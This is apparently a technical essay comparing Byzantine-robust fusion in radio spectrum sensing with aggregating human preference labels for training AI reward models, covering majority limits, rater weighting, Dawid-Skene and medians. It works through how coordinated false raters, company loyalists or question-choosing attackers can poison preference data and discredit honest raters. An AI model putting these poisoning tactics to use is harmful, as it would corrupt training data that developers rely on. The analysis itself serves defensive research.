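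Even when attackers control less than half of the nodes, reversing every report is not always their best strategy. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* considers an attacker who doesn't know the fusion rule and tries to make each report wrong as often as possible. If the channel is busy 90% of the time, the attacker's nodes with Pd = 0.8 and Pf = 0.1 should reverse their "busy" readings and leave their "idle" readings alone. Two-thirds of the "idle" readings are missed detections, so reversing them would correct more mistakes than it created.

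What the aggregator knows about the number of false reporters also matters. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) considers one case where each node is independently false with a known probability and another where the aggregator knows exactly how many nodes are false. The paper shows that false nodes don't necessarily cause the greatest loss by always reversing their reports.

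A two-node calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. The aggregator knows that exactly one of the two nodes is false, and the channel is busy half the time. With the usual Pd and Pf, if the false node reverses every reading, the two reports match 32% of the time when the channel is busy and 18% when it is idle. A match is therefore weak evidence that the channel is busy, and an aggregator that guesses busy when the reports match and idle when they differ is right 57% of the time. The false node can weaken this evidence by reversing all its "busy" readings but only 90% of its "idle" ones, which reduces the aggregator's best possible accuracy to 53%.

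So an aggregator that knows exactly how many nodes are false may still get some information from the reports when half of them are. This information is available because radios make the two kinds of error at different rates. It disappears if raters are right 75% of the time whichever response is better.

### Reports with more than two levels

Nadendla and colleagues found a much higher limit for nodes that report a measurement on a scale of M levels. In their model a false reporter replaces its true level with one of the others, chosen at random. The aggregator goes blind at

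a_blind = (M − 1) / M

This share is 50% for two levels, 75% for four and 87.5% for eight. With 256 levels, an attacker would have to control 99.6% of the nodes.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response may not give a developer the same protection, because the result assumes that attackers know neither the true state nor the thresholds that turn a measurement into a level, so they can only scramble the levels. A rater with an eight-point scale can read what each point means, and so can report "B is much better" whenever they think A is much better, and "B is slightly better" whenever they think A is slightly better. If half of all raters do this, and honest raters use both ends of the scale in the same way, each point is as likely to be reported when A is better as when B is better, and the limit returns to 50%.

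If the liars know the truth, the blinding fraction is d/(1 + d), where d is the largest difference that the true answer can make to the probability that an honest report falls in any given set of points on the scale. Since d can't exceed 1, the blinding fraction can't exceed one half, however fine the scale. A developer can still learn more about honest preferences from a finer scale, but it won't protect against a dishonest majority.

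### What names and repeated tasks add

The blinding fraction applies when the aggregator can't link reports to their senders or to earlier reports. Spectrum networks normally can link them, but two papers from the same research circle seem to disagree about how much this helps. *Collaborative spectrum sensing in the presence of byzantine attacks* (Anand, Rawat and colleagues, 2010) showed that above a certain share of false nodes, no reputation-based fusion scheme provides any gain. *Adaptive Learning of Byzantines' Behavior in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (Vempaty, Agrawal and colleagues, 2011) reported that an aggregator with data over time can identify the false nodes at any percentage.

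The share of false reporters a rule can withstand depends on what the aggregator compares each node with. Rawat and colleagues' reputation scheme counts how often each node disagrees with the combined decision, and this count becomes worthless once false nodes control that decision. The method of Vempaty and colleagues compares each node with the known behaviour of an honest one. If the channel is busy 30% of the time, an honest node with Pd = 0.8 and Pf = 0.1 reports "busy" in 31% of slots, and a node that reverses every report does so in 69%. A few hundred slots are enough to tell them apart, even if nine nodes in ten are false. The errors in the method's estimates shrink with the square root of the number of slots, so halving them takes four times as many slots.

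Preference labelling rarely offers a standard of this kind. If the developer shuffles the order of the two responses, honest raters and raters who reverse every preference will both choose the left-hand response half the time, so the developer can't tell from a single rater's totals which kind of rater they are.

Comparing raters with one another reveals more. Suppose ten raters judge the same comparisons. Five are honest and right 75% of the time, and the other five reverse their own equally good judgment. Two honest raters will agree on 62.5% of comparisons, as will two false ones, but an honest rater and a false one will agree on only 37.5%. Over several hundred comparisons, the developer would see two camps but could not tell which was honest, because both are equally consistent. A few audits, in which someone trustworthy determines the right answer, would identify the honest camp.

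Knowing who gave each label can also help when false raters are a minority but would still win an anonymous vote. If 40% of raters know the truth and always report the opposite, only 45% of all labels are right. But the false raters always agree with each other, while honest raters disagree fairly often. A developer who is confident that most raters are honest can therefore identify the false raters as the smaller group, at least until they learn to disagree occasionally.

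### Two worlds that produce the same reports

Every rule of this kind fails once honest raters are no longer a majority, and the same argument applies to all of them. Suppose ten raters, in two groups of five led by Anna and Ben, are judging whether response A or response B is better.

In one possible world, A is better, Anna's group is honest, and Ben's group lies by reporting exactly what honest raters would report if B were better, including the occasional mistake. In the other, B is better, Ben's group is honest, and Anna's group lies by reporting what honest raters would report if A were better.

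Anna's group favours A in both worlds, and Ben's group favours B in both. For each named rater, any given sequence of labels is as likely in one world as in the other, so collecting more labels doesn't help. A rule that uses only the labels must choose A equally often in both worlds, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. This holds whether the rule is a vote, a set of trust weights or a large neural network.

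The argument also works if fewer than half the raters are honest. If 40% are honest, another 40% can imitate the honest raters of the other world, and the remaining 20% can toss coins in both worlds. The argument fails when a majority is honest, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. That rater is honest in both worlds, so their labels depend on which world it is.

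Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, state a theorem of this type. Their learner repeatedly chooses an action, receives scores from several evaluators, and tries to earn the highest true reward. According to the theorem, in a region of cases where fewer than half the evaluators are honest, there are two worlds with identical scores but different best actions, so any learner without audits keeps losing reward there for as long as it runs.

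The theorem is right, but the printed proof doesn't establish it. Suppose 40% of evaluators are honest, the better action is worth 0.6 and the other is worth 0.4. In the printed construction, the adversaries score action 1 at 0.4 and action 2 at 0.6, plus noise, whichever action is better. If action 1 is better, the honest evaluators score it at 0.6, so its average score is 0.48. If action 2 is better, the honest evaluators score action 1 at 0.4, as the adversaries do, so action 1 averages 0.40. A learner with enough scores could therefore tell the two cases apart.

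The proof claims that swapping the worlds reflects both the honest scores and the adversaries' scores, leaving the mixture unchanged, but the adversaries' scores are fixed. Even if they were reflected too, the mixture would change from 40% of scores at 0.6 and 60% at 0.4 to 60% at 0.6 and 40% at 0.4. The mixtures would match only if exactly half the evaluators were honest. The construction as printed does show that following the majority fails, because the majority favours action 2 in both worlds and action 2 is wrong in one of them.

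This can be repaired by having some adversaries imitate the honest evaluators of the other world. In the example, 40% of evaluators are honest, 40% are imitators, and 20% give every action 0.5. In both worlds, each action then gets 0.6 from 40% of evaluators, 0.4 from another 40%, and 0.5 from the other 20%. If people are assigned to these roles at random and the learner doesn't know who has which role, the evaluators' full histories also match between the two worlds. The theorem allows this because it does not limit an adversary's bias.

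The repaired proof gives a slightly stronger result than the one Ghasemi and Crowley state. Their bound guarantees a loss of at least a quarter of the gap in reward between the two actions for each round in the disputed region, and the repaired proof raises this to half. A learner that chooses action 1 with probability q loses (1 − q) times the gap in one world and q times the gap in the other, and the larger of these is at least half the gap. Over 10,000 rounds, with 6% of them in the disputed region and a gap of 0.2, the guaranteed loss is at least 60 units of reward, compared with 30 under the printed bound.

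### The majority has to hold on every topic

The theorem requires a dishonest majority only in the disputed region. Even if every evaluator were honest everywhere else, the learner would have no way to find the right action in that region. Ghasemi and Crowley have in mind evaluators who are truthful about arithmetic but tell users what they want to hear about politics.

As in the earlier example of one company's products, most of the labels on one topic can be false even when few labels in the whole dataset are. Suppose that a dataset has 100,000 comparisons with one label each, that 4% of the labels are false, and that all the false labels fall on a topic that makes up 6% of the comparisons. That topic has 6,000 labels, of which 4,000, or two-thirds, are false.

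If the honest raters on that topic all agree, a reward model trained in the ordinary way will score the wrong response about 0.7 points higher than the right one. If the honest raters are right only 75% of the time and the false raters always choose the worse response, only a quarter of the topic's labels will be right, and the wrong response will lead by 1.1 points. In this second case, the wrong response leads whenever false raters supply more than a third of the topic's labels, or 2% of the whole dataset.

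A false majority can form without anyone lying. Ghasemi and Crowley count evaluators who lack expertise in a subject alongside those who are biased, and the same mathematics applies to both. If most raters share a mistaken belief about a medicine, their labels for it will form a false majority that cannot be distinguished from a true one using those labels alone.

A developer could check each topic separately, but liars can choose a topic that it hasn't thought to check, and a narrow topic needs very few of them. In the same dataset, a product that features in 0.2% of comparisons has 200 labels. A two-thirds false majority requires 134 false labels, fewer than the average MultiPref rater supplied, so one person who chose their own comparisons could supply them all. A developer that learns from its own users' ratings can't assign comparisons at random as a defence, because those users decide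 what to ask about.

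## Does weighting raters by their record carry over?

When most raters on a topic are honest, a developer who knows who gave each label can do better than counting every vote equally. Radio networks do this with trust weights, which set each node's influence according to its past reports. Crowdsourcing researchers developed a similar method, and several groups applied it to human judgments of AI output in 2026. It works well against careless raters and against false raters who act alone. It can fail badly when even two false raters favour the same answers, because the standard for judging raters comes from the raters' own labels.

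### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose a developer knows each rater's accuracy p, the chance that the rater picks the better response, and that raters make their mistakes independently. By Bayes' rule, a vote from that rater multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If either response is equally likely to be better at the start, the best rule adds up the votes for each response, giving each vote the weight

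w = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −1.10 |

One rater who is right 90% of the time counts as much as two who are each right 75% of the time. A rater who answers by coin toss has zero weight. A rater who consistently lies has a negative weight, which reverses their vote, so a rater who is right only 25% of the time is as useful as one who is right 75% of the time.

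The gain can be large. Suppose three honest raters are right 75% of the time, and two equally able raters always report the opposite of what they believe. A majority vote is right 62% of the time, worse than asking one honest rater. With the weights in the table, the same five votes give the right answer 90% of the time, which matches a majority vote of five honest raters.

Chair and Varshney published the radio version of this rule in 1986. A node has two error rates, so its two possible reports carry different weights. A "busy" report adds ln(Pd/Pf) to the evidence that the channel is busy, and an "idle" report adds ln((1 − Pd)/(1 − Pf)). For the usual node with Pd = 0.8 and Pf = 0.1, the two weights are +2.08 and −1.50.

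Finding p is difficult. If a developer could check all 184 labels from an average MultiPref rater, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the weight would be 1.10 ± 0.17. Ten checked labels would give a much less precise estimate, and a rater who got all ten right would receive an infinite weight. Practical systems prevent this by adding a few imaginary right and wrong answers to each rater's record. But usually nobody can check the labels, so both fields have looked for substitutes for checked labels.

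### Credit for agreeing with the group

The best-known radio substitute is the weighted sequential probability ratio test, which Chen, Park and Bian proposed in 2008. Zhu and Seo (2009), in *Enhanced Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio*, describe how it works:

1. Every node starts with a credit of zero. When its report matches the network's final decision, it gains one point, and when it doesn't, it loses one.
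2. The fusion centre turns credit into a weight between 0 and 1 by adding a small allowance (5 in the original) and dividing by the highest credit plus the same allowance. A node whose credit falls below −5 has no weight, so an honest node can survive a short run of bad luck.
3. The fusion centre asks nodes for reports one at a time, in random order. For each report it computes the likelihood ratio P(report | busy)/P(report | idle), raises it to the power of the node's weight, and multiplies the results together.
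4. If the product reaches an upper threshold, the fusion centre declares the channel busy. If it falls to a lower threshold, the channel is idle. Otherwise the fusion centre asks another node.

With Pd = 0.8 and Pf = 0.1, a "busy" report from a node with full weight multiplies the product by 8. A designer who wants at most about 1% of each kind of error would set the upper threshold near 99, so three such reports in a row would be enough to decide that the band is busy. A "busy" report from a node with a weight of one half multiplies the product by only 2.8, so the fusion centre would need five in a row.

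The test is slow because it gives full weight only to reports from the node with the most credit. In the original simulations, it needed four to five times as many reports as the unweighted version, so sensing took longer by the same factor.

Zhu and Seo divided each node's credit by the average credit instead of the highest, so the weights add up to roughly the number of nodes. The fusion centre also collects reports from the nodes with the most credit first, and each node adds a second bit to show whether its reading was clear or marginal. A marginal report gets half weight. Together these changes cut the number of reports by 40% at a comparable error rate. A second scheme, which replaces the likelihood ratios with a simpler running count, cut it by 75%. If the original test needs four to five times as many reports as the unweighted one, the second scheme needs about the same number as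 the unweighted test or up to a quarter more. However, a node with an excellent record can now have a weight above 1, which makes a good record more valuable to an attacker willing to earn one first.

Credit approximates log-odds reasonably well. In the long run, a node that agrees with the decision 90% of the time gains 0.8 points per slot and one that agrees 75% of the time gains 0.5, so the second has 0.63 of the first one's weight, compared with half under the log-odds rule. The rules differ more in how they treat a node that consistently lies. Credit weights stop at zero, so the node is ignored, whereas the log-odds rule would use its lies as evidence for the opposite of what it reports.

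The sequential part transfers less well to preference labels. Suppose a developer keeps asking raters who are right 75% of the time, and stops when the odds in favor of one response pass 99 to 1. That takes a lead of five votes, which needs about ten labels on average. MultiPref has only four labels per pair, so even a unanimous vote would fall short. Suppose instead that honest raters are evenly split because the question is one of taste. One side will still eventually lead by five by chance, after 25 labels on average, and the developer will then record a near-certain preference for that side.

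### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene published the crowdsourcing counterpart in 1979, for medical records in which several clinicians had assessed the same patient. Their method estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together. It keeps an error table for each rater, Cⱼ(t, k), the probability that rater j gives label k when the true answer is t. It also keeps π(t), the share of items whose true answer is t. The expectation-maximisation algorithm then repeats two steps.

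In the first step, it uses the current error tables to work out how probable each answer is for each item i, given the labels yᵢⱼ:

γᵢ(t) = π(t) · Πⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ) / Σₛ [π(s) · Πⱼ Cⱼ(s, yᵢⱼ)]

In the second, it treats those probabilities as fractional right answers and recounts each rater's errors over the items that the rater judged:

Cⱼ(t, k) = Σᵢ γᵢ(t) · [1 if yᵢⱼ = k, otherwise 0] / Σᵢ γᵢ(t)

π(t) = the average of γᵢ(t) over all items

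It usually starts from a majority vote and stops when the numbers settle.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Femi judge the same ten comparisons. All three agree on four, Femi disagrees with the other two on another four, and Dana and Eli are each the lone dissenter on one. For simplicity, assume that each rater has a single accuracy and that either response is equally likely to be better.

Dana and Eli agree with the majority vote 90% of the time and Femi 60%. If we take those rates as their accuracies, then where Femi stands alone, the odds against Femi are 9 × 9 / 1.5, or 54 to 1. Where Eli stands alone, the odds against Eli are 9 × 1.5 / 9, or 1.5 to 1. Re-estimating the accuracies with these odds gives 89% for Dana and Eli and 52% for Femi. After a few more rounds, Femi's estimated accuracy settles at 50%, and Femi has no influence.

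That is the right answer for Femi, who agreed with Dana on five of ten comparisons and with Eli on five, the rate expected from random votes. The original 60% was too high because Femi's own vote helped form some of the majorities.

The example also shows where the information comes from. If two raters with accuracies p and q make independent mistakes, and response A is better as often as B, their rate of agreement satisfies

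2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Dana and Eli agree on 80% of comparisons and disagree on 20%, a difference of 0.6. If they are equally accurate and err independently, this difference equals (2 × accuracy − 1)², so each is right about 89% of the time. An accuracy of 11% satisfies the same equation, but the method arrives at 89% because it starts from the majority vote. Two raters give only one equation for two unknown accuracies, so the method needs at least three raters whose comparisons overlap. It cannot estimate accuracy when each comparison has only one label.

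### How the two methods differ

Both methods score reporters by how well they match a combined answer, then use those scores to combine the reports again. The radio version does this as reports arrive, because the network has to decide about the channel immediately. Dawid and Skene's version can revise old answers. It also treats a close decision as uncertain, whereas in the radio version a node gains or loses a full point however close the decision was. Dawid and Skene's error tables also allow for liars, whose labels the method can reverse.

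These differences matter more for some attacks than others. The next table shows calculations for invented raters, not published results. Five people judge a very large number of comparisons. Three are honest and right 75% of the time, and two report falsely. The columns show how often the combined answer is right under a majority vote, a vote weighted by credit once the credits have settled, and Dawid and Skene's method.

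| What the two false raters do | Majority vote | Credit weights | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse their own judgment, which is as good as the honest raters' | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Know which response is better and always choose the other | 42% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Always choose the response that favours a certain company, which is better half the time | 70% | 70% | 50% |

Weighting works very well in the first two rows. Dawid and Skene's method does best against the liars who know the truth, because it reverses all their labels. Credit weights can only exclude those labels, which leaves the majority vote of the three honest raters.

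The third row is much worse. The two company loyalists always agree with each other, while the honest raters agree with each other only 62.5% of the time. The method assumes that raters agree because they have seen the truth. Under that assumption, the simplest explanation is that the loyalists are always right and the honest raters are guessing, so the method gives the loyalists all the influence. Their choice is right half the time, no better than chance. Credit weights do less damage because they respond less strongly to agreement, but the loyalists still have the most credit because they match the majority 78% of the time and the honest raters 72%.

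### Tests on human judgments

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) present the most direct application to preference training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They ran Dawid and Skene's updates on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with three possible labels (A, B or a tie), and trained on the inferred winners. They also gave each comparison a training weight that rises with agreement among its more reliable raters.

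They measured how often another model rated the trained model's answers above those of a fixed reference model. For Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with DPO, this win rate rose from 39.5% to 40.7% on AlpacaEval 2, or from 35.6% to 38.3% after correcting for answer length. On Arena-Hard, a harder test, it rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Across two datasets, two models, three training methods and three measures, the method did better in 32 of 36 cases. Fifteen of those gains were statistically significant, and the four losses were small.

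Most of the benefit came from estimating reliability. The Llama model scored 42.5% on Arena-Hard without that step, which is below ordinary DPO, and 45.4% without the training weights. Part of the reason may be that the method classes more comparisons as ties and drops them. It classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes.

Three details limit what these results show about false raters. Nobody planted false raters in the data, so the gains come from handling ordinary inconsistency. HelpSteer2 doesn't name its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who appeared in the same position in the list of labels as one rater, which means gains on that dataset can't come from learning whom to trust. The MultiPref raters with the lowest scores, below 0.4, had mostly labelled very few comparisons, so a developer who dismissed them as unreliable would mostly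 be penalizing people for being new.

The training weights also depart from the log-odds rule because they use the reliability score itself. A rater with a score of 0.8 therefore counts 1.6 times as much as one with 0.5, and even a rater who was usually wrong would still have some positive influence at this stage. A comparison on which reliable raters split evenly still gets a weight of one half, and a unanimous one can get at most 1.

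The evidence on planted false raters comes from simulations. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) simulated raters scoring six AI systems, with up to 40% of the raters adversarial. With no adversaries, the typical error in a system's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.045 under a majority vote and 0.037 under Dawid and Skene's method. With 40% adversaries, the errors were 0.092 and 0.059. (These figures are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.) The paper's own variant, which averages over the possible answers instead of choosing the most likely one, had an error of 0.074 with 40% adversaries.

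The order of the six systems hardly changed. Even the majority vote ranked 98.8% of pairs correctly when 40% of raters were adversaries, compared with 99.7% for Dawid and Skene's model. The simulation varied the share of adversaries but not which system they favoured, so it doesn't show what happens when they all favour the same one. The model also assumes that raters err independently given the true answer, and Bonagiri and colleagues list shared biases and social influence among the conditions that could break it.

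On real data, the benefit depended on how much raters disagreed. In MT-Bench, where 65 people compared six models' answers, raters labelled only 17% of responses unanimously. When the researchers repeatedly took random subsets of the raters, a model's rank varied by 0.26 places on average under a majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid and Skene, and 0.20 under the new variant. On two datasets with more agreement, the rankings never changed under any of the three methods. On a small medical dataset with two raters, the new variant was the least stable.

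*BayesJudge* (2026), by Zhang, Meng and colleagues, tested a single false rater more closely. They simulated 1,000 comparisons judged by an expert, a novice and two language models, one of which favoured whichever answer came first. They then added a rater who always answered "A". The estimated error table for that rater converged on "A" with probability 1, whatever the true answer. The average uncertainty about the comparisons rose only from 0.8176 to 0.8177, and the estimate of the expert's error table became slightly more accurate.

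This is close to the easiest possible case. A rater who always says "A" is equally likely to say it whichever response is better, so the label gives no evidence either way. One company loyalist would be just as harmless if the developer shuffled the order of the responses, because that rater would agree with each honest rater only half the time. The trouble in the earlier table starts with a second loyalist, but the *BayesJudge* test had only one false rater.

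Zhang and colleagues also assumed that raters, having passed some training or screening, are usually right. When they started the model with the opposite assumption, the error in its estimate of the expert rose from about 0.07 to as much as 0.20. Assuming that raters are usually right is sensible for a trained workforce, but much less so for anonymous app users.

### When the raters set their own standard

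A rater's record means little if it only shows agreement with the other raters. Another experiment in the *BayesJudge* paper shows how much depends on who those raters are. *BayesJudge* uses data from SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same summaries. It hides one person's labels at a time and tries to predict them from everyone else's.

Using only human labels, the model predicted crowdworkers' labels correctly 69% of the time and experts' labels 44% of the time. After the researchers added the judgments of one language model, GPT-4o-mini, and left the human labels unchanged, it was correct 42% of the time for crowdworkers and 65% for experts. The crowdworkers had been the majority, and GPT-4o-mini's judgments of quality were closer to the experts'. A scheme that rewards agreement would have reduced the experts' credit in the first case for knowing more than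 the crowd, and it would reduce a sincere dissenter's credit in the same way.

Feedback of this kind can also make trust weights useless without any attack. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, studied networks in which small evaluator models score other models' answers from 0 to 10. After each round, an evaluator's trust weight w changes to

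w × (1 + λ(0.5 − d))

where λ is a learning rate and d is the distance between its score and the consensus, divided by 10. The weight also has a fixed minimum and maximum.

Under this rule, an evaluator gains trust whenever its score is within five points of the consensus on a ten-point scale. One of the five evaluators tended to give better answers lower scores, with a correlation of −0.49 against the researchers' measure of quality, yet it was only 2.1 points from the consensus on average. If the learning rate were 0.1, its weight would double about every 25 rounds in which it took part, compared with about every 17 for a good evaluator. Both would soon reach the maximum in simulations that ran for 5,000 rounds.

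Tian and colleagues report that many weights did drift up in this way, until the weighted average was almost the same as the plain one. When four of the five evaluators were malicious, average rewards under both methods fell by 1.1% if the malicious evaluators added random noise and by 2.2% if they occasionally made large distortions. With the median score, rewards fell by only 0.5% and 0.8%. When the malicious evaluators all pushed scores in one direction, the median did somewhat worse than the average. For example, when they marked answers down, rewards fell by 57% with the median and 52% with the average.

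A better-chosen midpoint would fix the drift. If the typical deviation is 0.1, the rule could reduce trust when a rater's deviation exceeds 0.1 instead of 0.5. The radio test avoids the drift by comparing each node's credit with the best node's and setting no upper limit. Neither approach fixes the deeper fault, which is that the weights depend on "the same consensus that they help define".

### Framing an honest reporter

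If agreeing with the group earns trust, an attacker can destroy trust in honest reporters by making them disagree with the group. In a radio network, the attacker can do this without controlling any node, by pointing a directional antenna at one cluster of sensors and transmitting while the licensee is silent. All the sensors report truthfully, but that cluster reports "busy" and the rest report "idle", so the fusion centre lowers its trust in the minority.

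In simulations with 400 sensors and four such antennas, three different trust schemes lost roughly 15% to 45% of their total trust over 100 sensing periods. Wider beams did more damage until the false signal reached most of the network. Beyond that point, the sensors it missed were the minority and lost trust for reporting correctly. A defence that looks for tight geographical clusters of dissenting sensors prevented up to 95% of the damage, because a beam, unlike scattered liars, affects neighbouring sensors together.

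The same attack on raters would work through the questions they are asked. No published test of this seems to exist, but the mechanism is simple where outsiders can choose what raters see, as users of a chat application do. An attacker could submit many questions on which most people share a mistaken belief and a few raters know better. Suppose a well-informed rater has given 184 labels and agreed with the consensus on 80% of them, which earns a log-odds weight of 1.39. Answering forty of the attacker's questions correctly, each time against the majority, would reduce the rater's agreement to 66% and the weight to 0.65. If the developer uses one weight for every subject, the rater would then have less than half their earlier influence on questions unrelated to the attack.

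Raters have no map, and the framed expert's record looks just like that of someone who lies on one subject only.

### Using a trusted rater

A reference from outside the group removes this circularity. In a radio network, it could be a few sensors that the operator owns and guards. For preference labels, it could be a rater the developer has good reason to trust, or questions with known answers. Tian and colleagues suggest "occasional anchor tasks with stronger supervision" for their evaluator models.

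The agreement equation shows why even one trusted rater helps so much. If the developer knows that this rater is right 75% of the time, they can calculate every other rater's accuracy from how often the two agree. In the earlier example of two camps, the trusted rater would agree with one camp on 62.5% of comparisons and with the other on 37.5%, so the developer could tell which camp is honest. If another rater agrees with the trusted rater on 50% of comparisons, that rater's labels contain no information about quality. Both company loyalists would agree with the trusted rater at this rate, however often they agree with each other.

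None of this requires an honest majority, but the trusted rater's mistakes must be independent of everyone else's, and the two raters being compared must label many of the same comparisons. With 100 shared comparisons, the estimate of the other rater's accuracy has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from 25% easily, but not reliably from 60%. For an average MultiPref rater, 100 comparisons would be more than half of everything they labeled. Using known answers instead would reduce the error to about 4 points for the same number of comparisons, though someone has to establish those answers first.

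The trusted rater also has to be reliable on the subject being rated. If the trusted rater shares a common mistake about a medicine, raters who make the same mistake will gain weight on medical questions, and those who know better will lose it.

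## Do medians and trimmed means carry over?

Unlike trust weights, medians and trimmed means don't need a record of each rater's past labels, because they limit how far any one report can pull the result, whoever sent it. Radio networks use them when nodes report a measured energy, where they work well with modest drawbacks. They fit preference labels less well because a label is a choice between two responses, which gives no scale for taking a median until each rater has somehow scored each response. Even with scores, a few false reports can move a median much further than a mean when honest raters are split.

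### Seven energy reports

Suppose seven nodes report energies of 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3. The mean and the median are both 10.0. If the last node reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 22.8 and the median stays at 10.0. Even three nodes reporting 100 can raise the median no higher than 10.3, the highest honest report, and only if they are the three with the lowest true readings. A fourth false report of 100 raises the median to 100.

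An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of reports that can take arbitrary values while the estimate stays bounded. It is zero for the mean. With seven nodes, it is three in seven for the median, and it approaches one half as the number of nodes grows. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of reports from each end and averages the rest, so its breakdown point depends on how many it discards. If it discards one from each end in the seven-node network, it removes a single report of 100, but two such reports raise the result to 28.

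Radio engineers often want a reliable centre so that they can find the liars. The usual test, as Zhang and colleagues describe it in their survey, divides a report's distance from the mean by the standard deviation and treats a large result as suspicious. But a false report inflates both the mean and the standard deviation. The report of 100 is only about 2.27 standard deviations from the mean, which is practically the maximum for any one of seven reports, so a rule that removes reports beyond three would never remove any. If the engineer instead uses the median as the centre and measures spread by the median distance from it (multiplied by 1.48 to match a standard deviation under Gaussian noise), the same report is about 300 deviations from the centre. Small samples like this are normal in spectrum sensing, and Kaligineedi, Khabbazian and Bhargava (2011), in *Malicious User Detection in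 a Cognitive Radio Cooperative Sensing System*, list them among the constraints on an outlier test.

A bi-weight estimate applies the same idea more gradually. It starts from the median and gives a report x deviations away the weight (1 − (x/c)²)², or zero if x is greater than c. It then takes the weighted average as the new centre and repeats. With c = 2.5, a report one deviation away has a weight of 0.71, and one two deviations away has a weight of 0.13.

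In *Robust Statistics Evidence Based Secure Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Cognitive Radio Networks*, Simpson and Sun (2020) winsorise extreme readings, which means pulling them in instead of discarding them. They sort each node's past readings by whether the network decided "busy" or "idle", and move any reading more than 1.7 deviations from the centre to that limit. They then recompute the centre and spread until the values settle. A node whose typical reading is lower in busy slots than in idle ones is probably reversing its reports.

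### The price

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the mean of n reports has variance σ²/n. The variance of the median is approximately 1/(4nf²), where f is the noise's probability density at its centre. For Gaussian noise f is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the variance is approximately πσ²/(2n). The median therefore has 2/π, or about 64%, of the mean's efficiency, and a network that uses it needs 57% more nodes for the same precision. Trimming a tenth of the reports from each end keeps about 94% of the mean's efficiency, but the breakdown point is then only 10%.

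The loss can be small in practice. In *Robust Distributed Sequential Detection via Robust Estimation*, Hou, Leonard and Zoubir (2017) simulated 30 sensors that keep taking readings until they have enough evidence to decide. When 30% of the noise came from a much wider distribution, the version that averaged neighbours' evidence missed its error targets, and every version with a median or a similar estimator met them. The best of these took half a time step longer on average. The simulation included no deliberately false reports, though, and liars can tailor their reports to the test.

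*Block Outlier Methods for Malicious User Detection in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (Kalamkar, Singh and Banerjee, 2014) gives an example with 20 nodes, four of them false. Two of the false nodes reported energies 6.5 decibels too high, and the other two only 0.5 decibels too high. The software estimated the number of outliers from the largest gap in the data. That gap lay between the extreme reports and the mild ones, so it missed the mild ones. Repeating the search after each removal caught all four. When false nodes sent false reports at random, a median-based test found only some of them, while tests that checked a whole block of suspects together found them all.

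False reports can also shift the median when their share is below the breakdown point. If a share a of all reports is false and every false report is very high, the median moves to the 0.5/(1 − a) quantile of the honest reports. With 20% false reports, that is the 62.5th percentile, about a third of a standard deviation above the honest centre if the noise is Gaussian. With 40%, it is nearly a full standard deviation above. These shifts are small when the honest nodes roughly agree, as they do when they measure the same signal from similar positions.

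### A median of choices is a majority vote

If a preference label is 1 when the rater chose response A and 0 when the rater chose B, the median label is whichever value is more common. Taking the median is therefore the same as taking a majority vote.

Trimming can exaggerate the majority and even erase the minority when every rater is honest. Suppose seven of ten raters choose A and three choose B, so the mean is 0.7. Dropping two labels from each end leaves five votes for A and one for B, which raises the mean to 0.83. Dropping three from each end leaves only votes for A. This matters for reward models because the Bradley-Terry formula uses how often raters disagree to estimate the gap between two responses' scores. A 70% share implies a gap of 0.85 points, while a unanimous label sets no upper limit on the gap.

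To use a median for more than a vote, a developer needs a number from each rater for each response. The developer can ask for ratings, but people use rating scales differently, so one careful reader may give a 6 to a response that another gives a 9. Dividing each rater's scores by that rater's own range fails to correct for this when raters see different items. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that a broad class of such methods fails in this way.

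Allouah and colleagues give an example in which everyone agrees that four items are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2, but half the raters score only the first three and half only the last three. If each rater's scores are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the second item gets 0.33 from the first group and 0 from the second, and the third item gets 1 and 0.67. The raters now appear to disagree about both items. To correct this, Allouah and colleagues compare pairs of raters on the items both have scored and estimate how much to stretch and shift each rater's scale. This method needs raters to have scored items in common, and in a simulation with 150 raters and 300 items, it did worse than the simple rescaling when each rater had scored very few items.

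Another way is to fit a Bradley-Terry model to one rater's comparisons at a time. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, extend the model to answers on a sliding scale. They also pull scores mildly towards zero, so that an item with few comparisons gets a modest score. They prove that an item's score never falls when it does better in a comparison. They also prove that one new comparison can change the scores only by a bounded amount if answers are bounded, which limits the effect of a misclick.

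It works when a rater compares the same items repeatedly. But in most preference data, each comparison is about a new prompt, so each response appears only once in a rater's record. With an ordinary two-way choice and a standard normal prior, the fit would give every chosen response a score of 0.34 and every rejected one −0.34. Taking the median of those scores across raters gives the majority vote again.

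### Byzantine Spectral Ranking

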